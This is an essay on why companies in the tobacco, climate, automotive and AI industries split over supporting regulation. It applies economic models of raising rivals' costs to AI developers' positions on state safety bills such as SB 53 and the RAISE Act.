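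Market share is the obvious measurable difference between the two sides. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the smaller companies feared the advertising limits most. If no company can advertise freely, smokers are more likely to stay with brands they already know, which would help Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro. The cost of paperwork and testing is a less convincing explanation for Reynolds and Lorillard's opposition, since both companies were large enough to pay it, but it may have mattered to much smaller manufacturers.

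Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, agree that the law favoured the market leader, but think Philip Morris had further motives. In 1996 the company began an 11-year plan to restore its reputation. A legal paper it produced in 1998 proposed that the government take responsibility for keeping smokers informed about the risks and for making sure manufacturers didn't add to them. Glantz and colleagues infer that Philip Morris hoped regulation would protect it in court.

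Better protection in court could explain why a tobacco company might want regulation, but not why only one of the three largest did. The other two, Reynolds and Lorillard, sold similar products and faced similar lawsuits. They might have wanted the protection too, but worried more about losing customers to Marlboro.

Philip Morris also had more influence over the bill's text, which grew out of a compromise between the company and public health groups. The bill let products that were on the market by February 2007 stay there without FDA approval. It banned every added flavour except menthol, which many observers thought was exempted to win Philip Morris's support. The exemption probably helped Lorillard even more, because Lorillard made Newport, the best-selling menthol brand. Lorillard still opposed the bill, perhaps because the FDA could ban menthol later.

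Philip Morris's position on FDA regulation before 2009 depended on the terms. In 1996 it fought the agency's first attempt to regulate cigarettes, arguing that the FDA would have to ban them under the laws for drugs and medical devices. The Supreme Court struck that rule down in 2000. In 2001 the company published a paper in favour of FDA regulation under a new law written for cigarettes. A prediction based on its opposition in 1996 would have been wrong about its position in 2009.

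When President Obama signed the tobacco regulation act in June 2009, he presented it as a victory over decades of industry lobbying. The Washington Examiner's *Obama vs Reality on tobacco regulation* (2009) called this misleading because Philip Morris, the largest tobacco company, had backed the bill for years. Reynolds, Lorillard and four other companies soon sued to block parts of the law, but the U.S. government's *Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2009) does not list Philip Morris among the plaintiffs. A federal appeals court upheld most of the law in 2012.

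Philip Morris still sold about half of America's cigarettes ten years after the law passed. That fits the prediction that the law would protect the company's lead, but its share had also been fairly stable for years before the law.

### The 2009 cap-and-trade bill

In June 2009 the US House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill to limit the country's greenhouse gas emissions. Under cap-and-trade, the government sets a total limit and companies buy and sell permits to emit. The cost to each company depends heavily on how much carbon is emitted in making its product.

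Aluminium producers were on both sides. Smelting uses so much electricity that energy makes up about a fifth of production costs. Alcoa supported the bill, and Noranda Aluminum lobbied against it and threatened to move to Mexico. Kennard, in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, explains the split by their sources of power. Alcoa had long-term contracts for hydroelectricity that covered nearly 70% of its smelting. Noranda had one smelter, in Missouri, and bought its power from a utility that burned almost nothing but coal. (The 70% figure comes from a 2017 company report, so Alcoa's share in 2009 may have been somewhat different.)

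This is the clearest difference in the four cases. Before the bill existed, an outsider could have looked up both companies' electricity contracts and made a good guess about which would oppose it.

Kennard argues more generally that companies support costly climate rules when the rules cost their domestic competitors much more. This argument is hard to apply to aluminium, because its price is set on a world market. If Noranda had closed its only smelter, the world price would hardly have moved, so Alcoa would have gained little. The hydroelectric contracts explain why the bill would have cost Alcoa little, but they don't explain as well why Alcoa would have profited from it.

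Alcoa may have had other reasons. Climate policy could increase demand for aluminium, since lighter cars burn less fuel. Alcoa was also a founding member of the US Climate Action Partnership, a group of companies and environmental organisations whose proposals became the model for the House bill. Members could hope to influence how the government handed out permits. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that the EPA could regulate greenhouse gases under existing law, so a company that expected federal limits might have preferred a trading system it had helped to design.

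Support based on that last motive would depend on whether the alternative still looked likely. BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left the partnership in February 2010, when the bill was looking less likely to pass the Senate, and the Senate never passed it. Kennard notes that opposition had grown among Republican voters, so support from some large companies was not enough.

#### Xcel Energy's change of position

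Xcel Energy, the largest electricity company in Colorado, opposed a 2004 ballot measure that required utilities to get some of their power from renewable sources, but voters approved it. Xcel then found that it could comply with little effort, while the rule was much harder on competitors with older gas plants. Those plants could usually undercut Xcel because their owners had already paid off the construction costs. In 2007 Xcel joined a successful campaign for a stricter standard.

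Kennard attributes this to the market share that Xcel gained. Another possible explanation is that regulated utilities generally earn an approved return on what they invest, so a requirement to build new equipment can raise their profits even if they gain no market share.

Under either explanation, Xcel changed its mind after operating under the rule. Companies often don't know what a new duty will cost them, and may exaggerate the cost while fighting the proposal. Experience with California's law may likewise have made OpenAI more willing to accept the more demanding one in Illinois.

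### Carmakers and California's emission standards

California can set its own emission standards for new cars if the EPA grants it a waiver, and other states can then adopt the same standards. In 2018 the Trump administration proposed to freeze the national standards and preempt California's power to set stricter ones.

In July 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW voluntarily agreed with California to cut their new cars' emissions by about 3.7% a year. President Obama's rules had required cuts of roughly 5% a year, and the rule that the Trump administration eventually adopted required 1.5%. In October, General Motors (GM), Toyota, Fiat Chrysler and several smaller sellers joined a lawsuit on the administration's side.

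A measurable difference between the two groups is hard to find. Honda, which had one of the most efficient fleets in the country, fits the idea that companies support rules they can meet cheaply. But Ford supported the rules even though it depended on pickup trucks about as much as GM did, and Toyota opposed them even though it had pioneered the hybrid car. Ranking the carmakers by fuel economy and splitting the list in half would have put several of them in the wrong group.

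Volkswagen had a reason that Ford and Honda did not. After it admitted in 2015 to cheating on diesel emission tests, it agreed to spend $2 billion on electric car charging and other zero-emission projects in the United States, and it needed to repair its relations with California's regulators.

A better explanation may be that the companies disagreed about which rules would last. Carmakers plan models several years ahead and dislike building different versions for different states. Both groups said they wanted one national standard. The four that dealt with California offered to meet the agreed standard nationwide, hoping the state would accept it. The others expected, or at least hoped, that the federal government would win in court.

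GM left the lawsuit on 23 November 2020, less than three weeks after Joe Biden won the presidential election. Toyota and most of the others had left by early February. GM's factories and trucks were the same as in October, so the election must have changed its view of which side would win, or of how useful good relations with the White House were.

Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW also came under political pressure over their agreement with California. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated whether the agreement broke competition law, but it closed the investigation in February 2020 without bringing charges. The four companies kept to the agreement throughout, which suggests that they valued it for more than its publicity.

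The EPA restored California's waiver in 2022. In 2025, Congress passed resolutions to overturn approvals for some of the state's later vehicle rules. Even the carmakers that guessed correctly in 2019 therefore had a settled standard for only a few years.

### How common is support for regulation?

These four cases are not a representative sample. People remember DuPont and Philip Morris because it is surprising for a company to ask for rules on its own product, while routine opposition from trade associations rarely becomes a case study. Even DuPont resisted CFC controls for far longer than it supported them. The cases can therefore point to possible reasons an industry splits, but they provide very little evidence of how often it does.

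These cases also came with explanations. Once a researcher knows that Alcoa supported a bill and Noranda opposed it, at least one of the dozens of differences between the two companies will nearly always look like a cause. The carmaker case is a useful check because the obvious candidate, fuel economy, does not explain the split.

Studies of many companies at once avoid some of these problems. In *Doing it for the firms?*, a preliminary draft hosted by the business school IESE, Lastra-Anadón (2023) looked at who lobbied the European Commission on energy, environment and climate between November 2014 and October 2022. The Commission's register listed 628 meetings with senior officials, 473 of them with companies or business groups. Lastra-Anadón matched 377 of these to organisations that disclose their carbon emissions.

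Lastra-Anadón tested whether lobbying would be heaviest among companies with very high emissions, which would want to stop stricter rules, and those with very low emissions, which would want rules that burdened their competitors. Companies with the highest emissions had the most meetings, even after allowing for size and industry, but the expected supporters of stricter rules were largely absent.

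A second test compared companies by the number of climate policies in their home countries. Companies from countries with fewer policies had more meetings, but this pattern disappeared in a comparison of only European companies. The result for companies' own emissions is therefore stronger.

However, the study counts meetings and doesn't record what anyone asked for. It assumes that companies with high emissions want weaker rules, which the older cases show is risky. DuPont made more CFCs than anyone else and still backed a treaty to limit them. Alcoa backed cap-and-trade even though its industry used a lot of energy. A similar study of the 1980s might have counted DuPont's 1987 meetings as lobbying against the Montreal Protocol. High emitters may also meet officials more often because their operations are more complicated, as Lastra-Anadón acknowledges. The company comparison also excludes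 meetings by trade associations.

Share prices also give a rough indication of how many companies might gain from a rule. Kennard measured how the shares of American manufacturers moved in the ten days after the House passed the cap-and-trade bill, compared with how they would normally have moved with the market. The average effect was negative, but in many industries a minority of companies did better than expected.

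Some of those companies would have done well that week by chance, so Kennard's results don't show exactly which companies stood to gain. But a negative average with a minority of winners is about what one would expect if most companies have reason to oppose a rule and a few have reason to support it. The economists Macedoni and Weinberger studied over 20,000 lobbying reports from across the US economy and found that large companies were more likely to support regulation.

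It is therefore fairest to start by assuming that a company will oppose a costly new rule, or let its trade association oppose it, unless there is a specific reason to expect otherwise. On that assumption, Anthropic's endorsements of AI bills need more explanation than Google's objections.

### What separated the sides, and where AI differs

Relative cost fits the cases of DuPont, Philip Morris, Alcoa and Xcel reasonably well, but it does not explain the carmakers. The kinds of cost also differed between companies. DuPont had a weak product and a possible replacement, Philip Morris had the best-known brand, and Alcoa and Xcel had cleaner or newer sources of power.

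In nearly all the cases, companies' positions depended partly on what they expected to happen without the rule. DuPont compared the treaty with stricter American rules, and the carmakers compared a deal with California with years of uncertainty. A company's support for a rule can disappear when the alternative does, even if the rule stays the same. An AI company's position on a state bill may therefore depend on whether it expects Congress to act and, if so, to override the states.

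The supporters also helped shape the text. Philip Morris negotiated for years, and Alcoa's coalition supplied a draft. Their support is evidence that they could accept those particular terms. Anthropic's work on its own federal bill looks similar in this respect, although a company that sincerely wanted strong rules would also try to write them.

AI products change faster than those of the older industries. Alcoa could count on its hydroelectric contracts for many years, and Noranda could not easily move its smelter away from coal. An AI developer that already tests its models for dangerous abilities would spend less to meet a testing requirement than a competitor that does not, but the competitor could hire staff and outside evaluators within months. Such a small, short-lived advantage gives the developer less reason to support a law that may last for decades. Rapid change also makes predictions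 go out of date quickly, since the company with the most capable model when a bill is introduced may not have it when the bill takes effect.

Some AI developers also depend more on the product being regulated than CFC producers did. Falkner reports that CFCs brought in only about 0.5% of revenue at Hoechst, the largest German producer, which made them easier to give up. Google and Microsoft have other large businesses, but OpenAI and Anthropic depend on their models for almost all their revenue. By this reasoning, Anthropic should be among the companies most cautious about regulation, but its record suggests the opposite.

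The small number of frontier developers is less unusual. Fewer than half a dozen companies dominated CFC production, and DuPont split a previously united industry when it changed sides. One large AI company could have a similar effect. But with so few companies, one chief executive's beliefs can outweigh the economic factors that show up in studies of thousands of firms. Seven developers and a handful of bills are also too few to test an explanation properly, because several theories will fit the record equally well.

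The largest difference from AI is the evidence of harm. By 1988 scientists had measured the loss of ozone and found chlorine compounds in the air over Antarctica. When Congress debated the 2009 tobacco law, officials estimated that tobacco killed more than 400,000 people a year in the United States. Power companies could calculate their carbon emissions from the fuel they burned. Companies in these industries still disagreed about what to do, but it became harder for them to deny the problem.

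Laws such as SB 53 are meant to prevent harms from frontier AI that would be rare and very large. Regulators have no yearly count of such harms, so they must rely on tests of what models can do and arguments about how people might use them. Two companies can look at the same test results and honestly disagree about how much harm a rule would prevent. This gives a company's convictions more influence over its position, and makes it easier for the company to disguise self-interest as scientific doubt.

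AI companies also control much of the evidence about their models' risks. Government scientists could measure the ozone layer without DuPont's permission, but outside evaluators cannot examine an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access. The Massachusetts proposal would require that access, so the companies' disagreement over it is partly about who gets to assess those risks.

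## Does a strong market position make a company favour safety rules?

An AI company's size is a poor predictor of whether it backs safety rules. Google and Meta are two of the largest companies that train frontier models, and both have opposed several of the rules. Anthropic began endorsing them when it was a small fraction of their size. Preparedness is a more plausible explanation, since a company that already does what a rule requires can gain while its competitors catch up. But the laws passed so far are cheap to follow and exempt most small developers, so even a well-prepared company has little to gain from them.

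### How a costly rule can raise profits

*A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) shows that a company in a competitive market gains from a rule that raises its average cost if the rule raises the market price by more. If complying adds $1 to the cost of each unit and the price rises by $2, the company earns $1 more on every unit.

The price rises most when the rule applies to producers who were barely covering their costs, because they must charge more or stop selling. It rises least when customers can easily switch to another product. An AI developer's customers may be able to switch to a cheap model from a company too small for the rule to cover, which would limit how far the developer could raise its prices.

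A fixed cost, such as an annual audit, affects prices less directly. It does not change what a developer pays to serve one more customer, so the price does not change at first. But it can cause a small competitor to leave the market, or a new one not to enter, and the remaining companies can then charge more.

Salop and colleagues point out that the same rule can protect consumers and enrich some producers, so a company's gain does not make the rule a bad one. They suggest a more limited test. If a rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs, a wish to raise those costs can't explain why a company wanted it.

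### Kennard's two-company model

Kennard models this idea with two companies that sell the same product and lobby over a rule's strictness, r. Each company has a level of preparedness, F, which in climate policy might mean newer equipment or cleaner electricity. The rule adds r/F to the cost of each unit, so a company that is twice as prepared has half the added cost per unit.

Both companies choose how much to produce, and the price falls as their combined output grows. If α is the strength of demand and q₁ and q₂ are the two outputs, the price is α − q₁ − q₂. The first company's profit is its output times its margin:

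q₁ × (α − q₁ − q₂ − r/F₁)

Its most profitable output is half of (α − q₂ − r/F₁). The second company makes the same calculation, and solving the two equations together gives:

q₁ = (α + rγ₁)/3, where γ₁ = 1/F₂ − 2/F₁

At this output the company's margin happens to equal its output, so its profit is the output squared, or (α + rγ₁)²/9.

A stricter rule raises the company's profit only if γ₁ is above zero, which requires its preparedness, F₁, to be more than twice its rival's, F₂. This is because the company pays all of its own extra cost, while the price rises by only a third of the two companies' combined extra costs.

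The table works this out for α = 10 and r = 2.

| Preparedness of the two companies | Profit of the better-prepared company | Profit of its rival |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 4 against 1 | 13.4 | 4.7 |
| 1.5 against 1 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| 4 against 2.5 | 10.7 | 8.8 |

When the stronger company's preparedness is 4 and its rival's is 1, the rule adds 0.50 to the stronger company's cost per unit and 2.00 to its rival's. The price rises by 0.83, which is more than the stronger company's added cost, so that company gains. If its preparedness is 1.5 instead, its cost per unit rises by 1.33 but the price rises by only 1.11, and both companies lose.

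In the last row, the weaker company has improved, and the stronger one now loses from the rule instead of gaining. Kennard shows that making compliance easier for the weaker company can therefore lead to a weaker rule, because the rule loses its only corporate supporter. This matters for AI because a poorly prepared developer can catch up quickly.

The requirement to be twice as prepared applies only when there are two companies. Kennard also derives a version for more companies, in which the necessary lead shrinks as more regulated competitors join the market. With seven companies, all subject to the rule, a company gains if it is about 17% better prepared than the harmonic mean of the other six, an average that gives extra weight to the least prepared. In this version, several companies can gain at once at the expense of one or two less prepared companies.

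The model also implies that supporters will spend little on lobbying where policymakers do not want a rule, while opponents will keep spending to block one. This could be one reason AI companies have endorsed rules mainly in states whose legislators were already keen to pass them.

#### The test on the 2009 climate bill

Kennard tested the idea on the cap-and-trade bill that divided Alcoa and Noranda, using data on publicly traded American companies. A company counted as a supporter if it disclosed lobbying on the bill and publicly backed it. Kennard estimated competitors' costs with two measures, the share of a company's competitors located where power stations relied heavily on coal and the share located near coal reserves.

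Companies whose competitors faced high costs were more likely to lobby for the bill. A one-standard-deviation increase in either measure was associated with a roughly 70% higher chance of lobbying for it. The increase is relative to a low starting rate, since most companies in the sample did not lobby on the bill.

Neither market share nor the company's own expected cost had a clear effect. The second result fits the theory poorly, because in the model a company's own cost should count twice as much as its rival's. Kennard suggests that the age and efficiency of a company's plant may matter more than its location. Location may also be too rough a guide to a single company's costs, though the errors partly cancel out in an average across many competitors.

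The results are correlations. In Kennard's supplementary tables, the measure based on coal use narrowly loses statistical significance after a correction for how rare supportive lobbying was. The measure based on coal reserves, which covers about five times as many companies, remains significant.

### When the same cost drives small companies out

Macedoni and Weinberger start from a rule that costs every company the same amount. Suppose a market has one large company making $50 million a year in profit, a medium one making $5 million and ten small ones making $1 million each, and a rule costs each company $2 million a year. The small companies close, and the customers they leave are worth $10 million a year in profit. If the two remaining companies divide those customers in proportion to their size, the large one gains about $9 million and ends up about $7 million better off. The medium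 one gains less than $1 million, so the rule leaves it worse off even though ten of its competitors have closed.

The full model in Macedoni and Weinberger's 2024 draft of *Lobbying for Regulations* has many companies that differ in productivity. Only those much more productive than the least productive survivor gain when a rule raises fixed costs. If a rule instead raises every company's per-unit costs by the same proportion, none gains an advantage, so none lobbies for it. The benefit to large companies should be greatest in industries that already have a few dominant sellers and high fixed costs, as frontier AI does.

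#### What the lobbying reports show

To test this, Macedoni and Weinberger sorted more than 20,000 American lobbying reports by the position each company took. They classified a sample by hand, then trained a computer model to classify the rest with 86–87% accuracy.

Among companies with the same amount of capital, those at the 75th percentile of sales were 12 percentage points more likely to support stricter rules than those at the 25th. The pattern was strongest in concentrated industries and in those where compliance costs are mostly fixed.

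Large companies might also support rules so that they can influence the details, advertise their reliability or improve their reputation. Macedoni and Weinberger checked these possibilities using lobbying budgets, research spending and ratings of social and environmental conduct. Each measure was sometimes associated with support for regulation, but the effect of company size remained.

In the latest version of *Lobbying for Regulations*, Macedoni and Weinberger (2026) report that companies with expensive equipment, heavy debts and assets that were hard to repurpose tended to oppose regulation. A chemical company may have to rebuild a plant to meet a new rule, and a company deep in debt may struggle to borrow the money. In the 2024 draft, companies whose main assets were intangible, such as software or patents, were more likely to support regulation.

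The 12-point estimate deserves some caution. In the preferred estimates of the 2024 draft, a company with ten times the sales was only about 0.3 percentage points more likely to support stricter rules. Those estimates did not hold capital constant, which probably explains part of the difference, because large companies tend to own more capital and capital makes them more likely to oppose such rules. The two versions also classified different numbers of reports, but the change is still very large for one finding.

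About 79% of the hand-classified reports with a clear position favoured stricter rules, but in the 2024 draft the computer put the share at 97%, which is oddly high because few industries show that much support. Companies do not have to state a position in these reports, and those that oppose a safety rule have good reason not to say so. The study is therefore better evidence of which companies advertise their support than of how common support is.

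#### Where the two theories disagree

Companies use regulation against their competitors in both Kennard's model and Macedoni and Weinberger's, but the two models differ on which companies support it. In Kennard's model, the best-prepared company does, whatever its size, and the cost of the regulation has to grow with sales. Macedoni and Weinberger's supporter is the largest company, even if it is no better prepared than the others, and the cost has to be fixed. That company also gains only if some smaller ones leave the market, whereas every company stays in Kennard's model.

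Applied to AI, Macedoni and Weinberger's theory predicts that Google and Meta would support safety rules. Kennard's theory predicts support from a company such as Anthropic, if it really is better prepared for the rules. Which theory applies depends on what the rules cost and who pays.

### What the rules would cost AI developers

Most of the published estimates are for other rules, and several come from people with a stake in the answer. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most powerful models report to it every quarter. Officials expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, for at most 15 companies (Rinehart, 2025, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*). That is about 333 hours per company if all 15 had to report, or 1,000 if only five did.

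Industry groups said the estimate was far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at between $570,000 and $815,500 per company each year. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers, and their estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. This is only a rough check, because the chatbots had never filled in the forms. At the $100 an hour that California's economists assumed for lawyers, even 1,140 hours would cost only about $115,000.

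European estimates vary more. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with the strictest version of the Act then under discussion would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, though it describes its assumptions as very conservative. The highest percentage is almost twenty times the lowest, as one would expect if cheap and expensive models had similar fixed compliance costs.

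At the other extreme, *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates that the AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system, or as much as €400,000 for some types. Those estimates are for AI systems in general, many of which cost far less to build than a frontier model. A €400,000 bill could bankrupt a small software company, but it is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

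The table compares some of these costs with revenue. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024. Anthropic said in September 2025, the month it endorsed SB 53, that its sales were running at more than $5 billion a year. The row on outside evaluations is based on four a year, roughly what the Massachusetts proposal would require, at an invented price of $2 million each.

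| Yearly cost | Developer with $500 million in revenue | Anthropic, September 2025 | Alphabet, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reports, official estimate ($34,000) | 0.007% | 0.0007% | 0.00001% |
| Quarterly reports, highest business estimate ($815,500) | 0.16% | 0.02% | 0.0002% |
| One maximum New York fine for a repeat violation ($3 million) | 0.6% | 0.06% | 0.0009% |
| Four outside evaluations ($8 million) | 1.6% | 0.16% | 0.002% |

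None of these costs would force a developer of this size out of the market. Only the evaluations come close to a serious expense, and only for a company that has just crossed the revenue threshold. For Alphabet every figure in the table is trivial, so the evaluators' fees are unlikely to be why Google opposed the Massachusetts proposal.

New York's original RAISE Act allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the amendments cut both by 90%, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the largest fine for a repeat violation fell from 6% of revenue to 0.6%.

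#### Costs that the estimates leave out

Legal uncertainty could cost developers more than paperwork does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that SB 53 can penalise a developer for violating its own safety plan, but that what counts as a violation remains unclear. New York also lets regulators write further rules, as Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes, so a developer can't know its eventual costs from the statute alone. A large legal department helps with both problems, which gives Google and Meta a modest advantage.

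A rule could also require developers to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety, though none of the state laws does. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that safety accounted for about 6% of its research computing. A 6% minimum would require almost no change from Anthropic, while a competitor at 2% would have to move 4% of its research computing from other work to safety, which would hurt it far more than an audit fee. But the estimate is based on rough labels covering a single week, and a fair comparison would need figures from other developers, counted in the same way.

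Rules that add a cost to every use of a model would come closest to fitting Kennard's theory. For example, a duty to screen each answer for dangerous information would add computing costs, giving a developer with an efficient filter an advantage over one with an inefficient filter. SB 53 leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer, so most of the costs it imposes directly are fixed. In Kennard's model, a fixed cost simply comes out of profits, so a better-prepared developer only loses less than its rivals.

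### What happens when small developers are exempt

Macedoni and Weinberger describe large companies gaining from a rule because small ones that can't afford to comply shut down. Exempting small developers removes most of that gain. SB 53 exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue from the full safety plan, and its reporting requirement costs them little unless they have a serious incident.

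In Kennard's model, the same exemption makes it harder for large developers to gain from the rule. Kennard considers foreign producers who sell in the same market without having to follow the rule, and small exempt developers are in much the same position. They benefit from any price increase without bearing the cost of compliance. If three exempt companies join the seven regulated ones in the earlier example, the lead a regulated company needs over its regulated rivals rises from about 17% to 67%. The exact numbers assume that all companies sell the same product, which AI developers do not. But the direction of the effect seems right, and it implies that a developer hoping to hurt start-ups should want a low threshold or none.

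New York's RAISE Act offers a partial test of whether large AI companies support safety rules in order to drive out start-ups. The act as passed used the cost of training computation to decide which developers to cover, and amendments replaced this with $500 million in revenue (National Law Review, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). The change protected small companies, yet Anthropic and OpenAI spoke more warmly of the amended law. They may simply have liked the lower fines and lighter duties that the amendments also introduced, but their reaction is hard to reconcile with that motive.

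SB 1047 is a better test because it would have imposed far heavier duties and had no exemption for companies with low revenue. If large AI companies wanted fixed costs to drive out some of their competitors, SB 1047 was their best opportunity so far, yet OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it.

Safety rules could still give some companies an advantage despite the exemption. A start-up that plans to train frontier models also hopes to earn more than $500 million one day, so its investors may take the later costs into account. Large developers also compete with each other, and a rule can hurt one that is poorly prepared. But CSIS found that the laws that passed mostly follow what the industry was already doing, so a large developer would have to be unusually careless to fall far behind.

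### Why Google, Meta and Anthropic do not fit

Google and Meta are larger than Anthropic but have supported regulation less, so size doesn't seem to lead AI companies to support it. That may depend partly on how size is measured. Meta has enormous revenue, but nearly all of it comes from advertising. In the market for frontier models, it was closer to a challenger than a leader in 2025, when its models trailed the best from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

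In the model in *Market Competition and Political Influence* (Foarta, Callander and Sugaya, 2021), a policymaker can shut out the leading company's competitor by setting a technical standard that only the leader can meet. The leader will pay for this protection while its advantage is small, but has less reason to pay once it is far enough ahead to win without it.

Market position could explain why Meta opposed strict rules, but so could its practice of publishing model weights. It explains Google's position less well. Google has been at or near the front in AI, but OpenAI and Anthropic have been close behind or ahead of it, so Google is hardly too dominant to need protection.

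OpenAI's history fits the theory somewhat better. In May 2023, when ChatGPT had few serious competitors, its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate committee that the government license the most capable models. By August 2024 several companies had models of similar quality, and OpenAI was opposing SB 1047, which was milder than a licence in some respects. A market leader that wanted protection from competitors might behave this way. But Altman risked little by suggesting a licence when there was no bill to vote on, and many companies find regulation more attractive before anyone writes the details.

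The finding on capital might also explain the large opponents' position, though it fits limits on training better than safety plans or outside evaluations. Google and Meta own data centres worth many billions of dollars, and Macedoni and Weinberger found that companies with heavy physical investment tended to oppose new rules. They attribute this to such companies having to rebuild or adapt what they own. A safety plan or an outside evaluation does not require anyone to rebuild a data centre, and if a rule delays a new chatbot, the same chips can serve advertising or search. A rule that limited training itself could leave expensive equipment idle.

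#### Is Anthropic better prepared?

Anthropic's support fits Kennard's theory better than Macedoni and Weinberger's. The company has spent years on safety research and was publishing a safety plan well before California required one, so it had less to change than a competitor that had done neither.

Most of Anthropic's competitors, including OpenAI and Google, also had safety teams and had published safety plans before SB 53. OpenAI and Google were therefore probably about as prepared for the law as Anthropic was. If preparedness were the main reason Anthropic endorsed it, the other two should have been mildly opposed at worst, but OpenAI went as far as asking the governor for a way around the state's rules.

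Massachusetts is a more plausible case. Few developers have had outsiders examine their most capable internal models about four times a year, and a company with more experience working with evaluators would find it easier to start. Anthropic could have that advantage. A fair test would compare how many staff each developer already has doing this work, how often outsiders test its models and what access those outsiders get. Published safety plans are easier to compare, but a company can write a good plan without having the staff to carry it out.

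Anthropic's support for safety rules has also grown with the company. Its revenue multiplied between 2024, when it hesitated over SB 1047, and 2026, when it backed the Massachusetts proposal. Macedoni and Weinberger would predict this pattern for a single company over time. However, OpenAI was larger than Anthropic when it opposed SB 53, and had grown further by the time it opposed the Massachusetts proposal. Anthropic's models also improved rapidly as the company grew, which may have made it more worried about them.

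### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them to its own advantage. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation normally ends this way. Critics of AI safety laws often make a narrower accusation, that the companies warning about catastrophic risks want rules that will burden everyone else.

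In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. The following month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused people warning about AI-run cyberattacks of trying to regulate open models out of existence.

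The accusation has some support in economics. Philip Morris gained from the tobacco law it backed, and the lobbying studies suggest that its case was not entirely unusual. An AI company also has unusual influence over what lawmakers believe about the risks, because it runs many of the tests and decides which results to publish. Some companies might use that influence against a competitor.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes a broader version of the argument that does not depend on bad faith. Large technology companies put more effort into shaping a rule than the public does, because they gain a lot from it while the costs of a poor rule are spread thinly across the public. Regulators who lack expertise also turn to the industry for help. Dickinson therefore thinks that laws written for a specific technology tend to entrench the leading companies and discourage experiments.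 He would rely mainly on older general law, such as the law on fraud and compensation for harm.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the accusations a week after Sacks's post. He said that Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for companies with under $500 million in revenue and had proposed an early version of it. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. The customer argument is weaker than the exemption argument, because a company can want many start-ups to buy its models but very few to compete with it.

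The exemption is a strong argument against Sacks's claim about start-ups. Anthropic also complained that the large fines in the first version of the RAISE Act could hurt smaller companies. A company trying to use fixed costs against small competitors would have kept quiet about both the exemption and the fines. SB 53 is a poor way to raise rivals' costs by the test that Salop and colleagues propose, so that motive is unlikely to be the main reason Anthropic supported it.

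The reply is weaker against the suspicion that Anthropic wants to burden its large competitors. The Massachusetts proposal would cost them more than SB 53 does, and they might find it harder to meet than Anthropic would. But Anthropic would also have to give outsiders access to its models and publish their criticisms. Because nearly all its revenue depends on those models, it could lose more from a bad report than Google would pay in evaluators' fees.

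Dickinson's argument applies at least as well to the companies on the other side of these disputes. Large companies and their trade associations fought the outside audits in New York, and legislators removed them. The companies the law was meant to restrain had influenced it and made it weaker. Critics worried about capture should examine the companies that lobbied to soften a bill as closely as the one that endorsed it. Anthropic belongs in both groups, since the federal bill it circulated in 2026 would have let evaluators certify themselves and would have overridden the state laws it had supported.

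Lawmakers can make regulatory capture less likely without deciding which companies are sincere. They can exempt small developers, let several competing firms carry out the evaluations, and stop any one developer's internal practice from becoming the legal standard. A company that supported a bill only because it burdened competitors would then have less reason to support it.

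## Does owning chips and data centres change a company's position?

What a company owns predicts its position on chip rules fairly well, but it is a poor predictor of its position on safety rules for models. Nvidia has fought limits on where it can sell its chips, while some of its largest customers have supported those limits. Anthropic and OpenAI both rent most of their computing power, yet they took opposite sides on SB 53 and the Massachusetts proposal.

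### What each company has to sell

Nvidia has about 80% of the AI chip market, according to investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia’s China chip exports* (2025). It loses sales when a rule takes away customers or reduces the computing they need, and it earns much the same from a chip whether the model running on it is open or closed. Nvidia would therefore probably oppose limits on exports, on training and on open-weight release. It would probably object less to a law that only required more testing, since tests use chips too.

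Google, Microsoft and Amazon own data centres, rent computing power to other companies and build their own models. They gain from rules that make chips easier for American companies to get, and lose from rules that restrict where they can build or whom they can serve. Their customers can run open models on rented computers as easily as closed ones, so they would lose some business if regulators limited open weights.

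Anthropic and OpenAI earn their money by selling access to models whose weights they mostly keep private. Chip export controls slow their Chinese competitors and cost the two companies few sales. A free model of similar quality could force them to lower their prices.

Meta uses its data centres mainly for its own advertising-funded services. For years it published the weights of its Llama models, and it gave up little revenue by doing so because it did not depend on selling access to them. At the time, a limit on open weights would have hurt Meta more than any other large American developer. That is probably less true now, since its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2025 that Meta would be careful about which models it published.

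### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that China's AI chip market could reach $50 billion by 2026, while Nvidia's quarterly revenue from the country had just fallen from $5.5 billion to $2.8 billion, The Decoder reported. Huang has since said that Nvidia's share of that market is zero and that the export policy has "largely backfired", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*.

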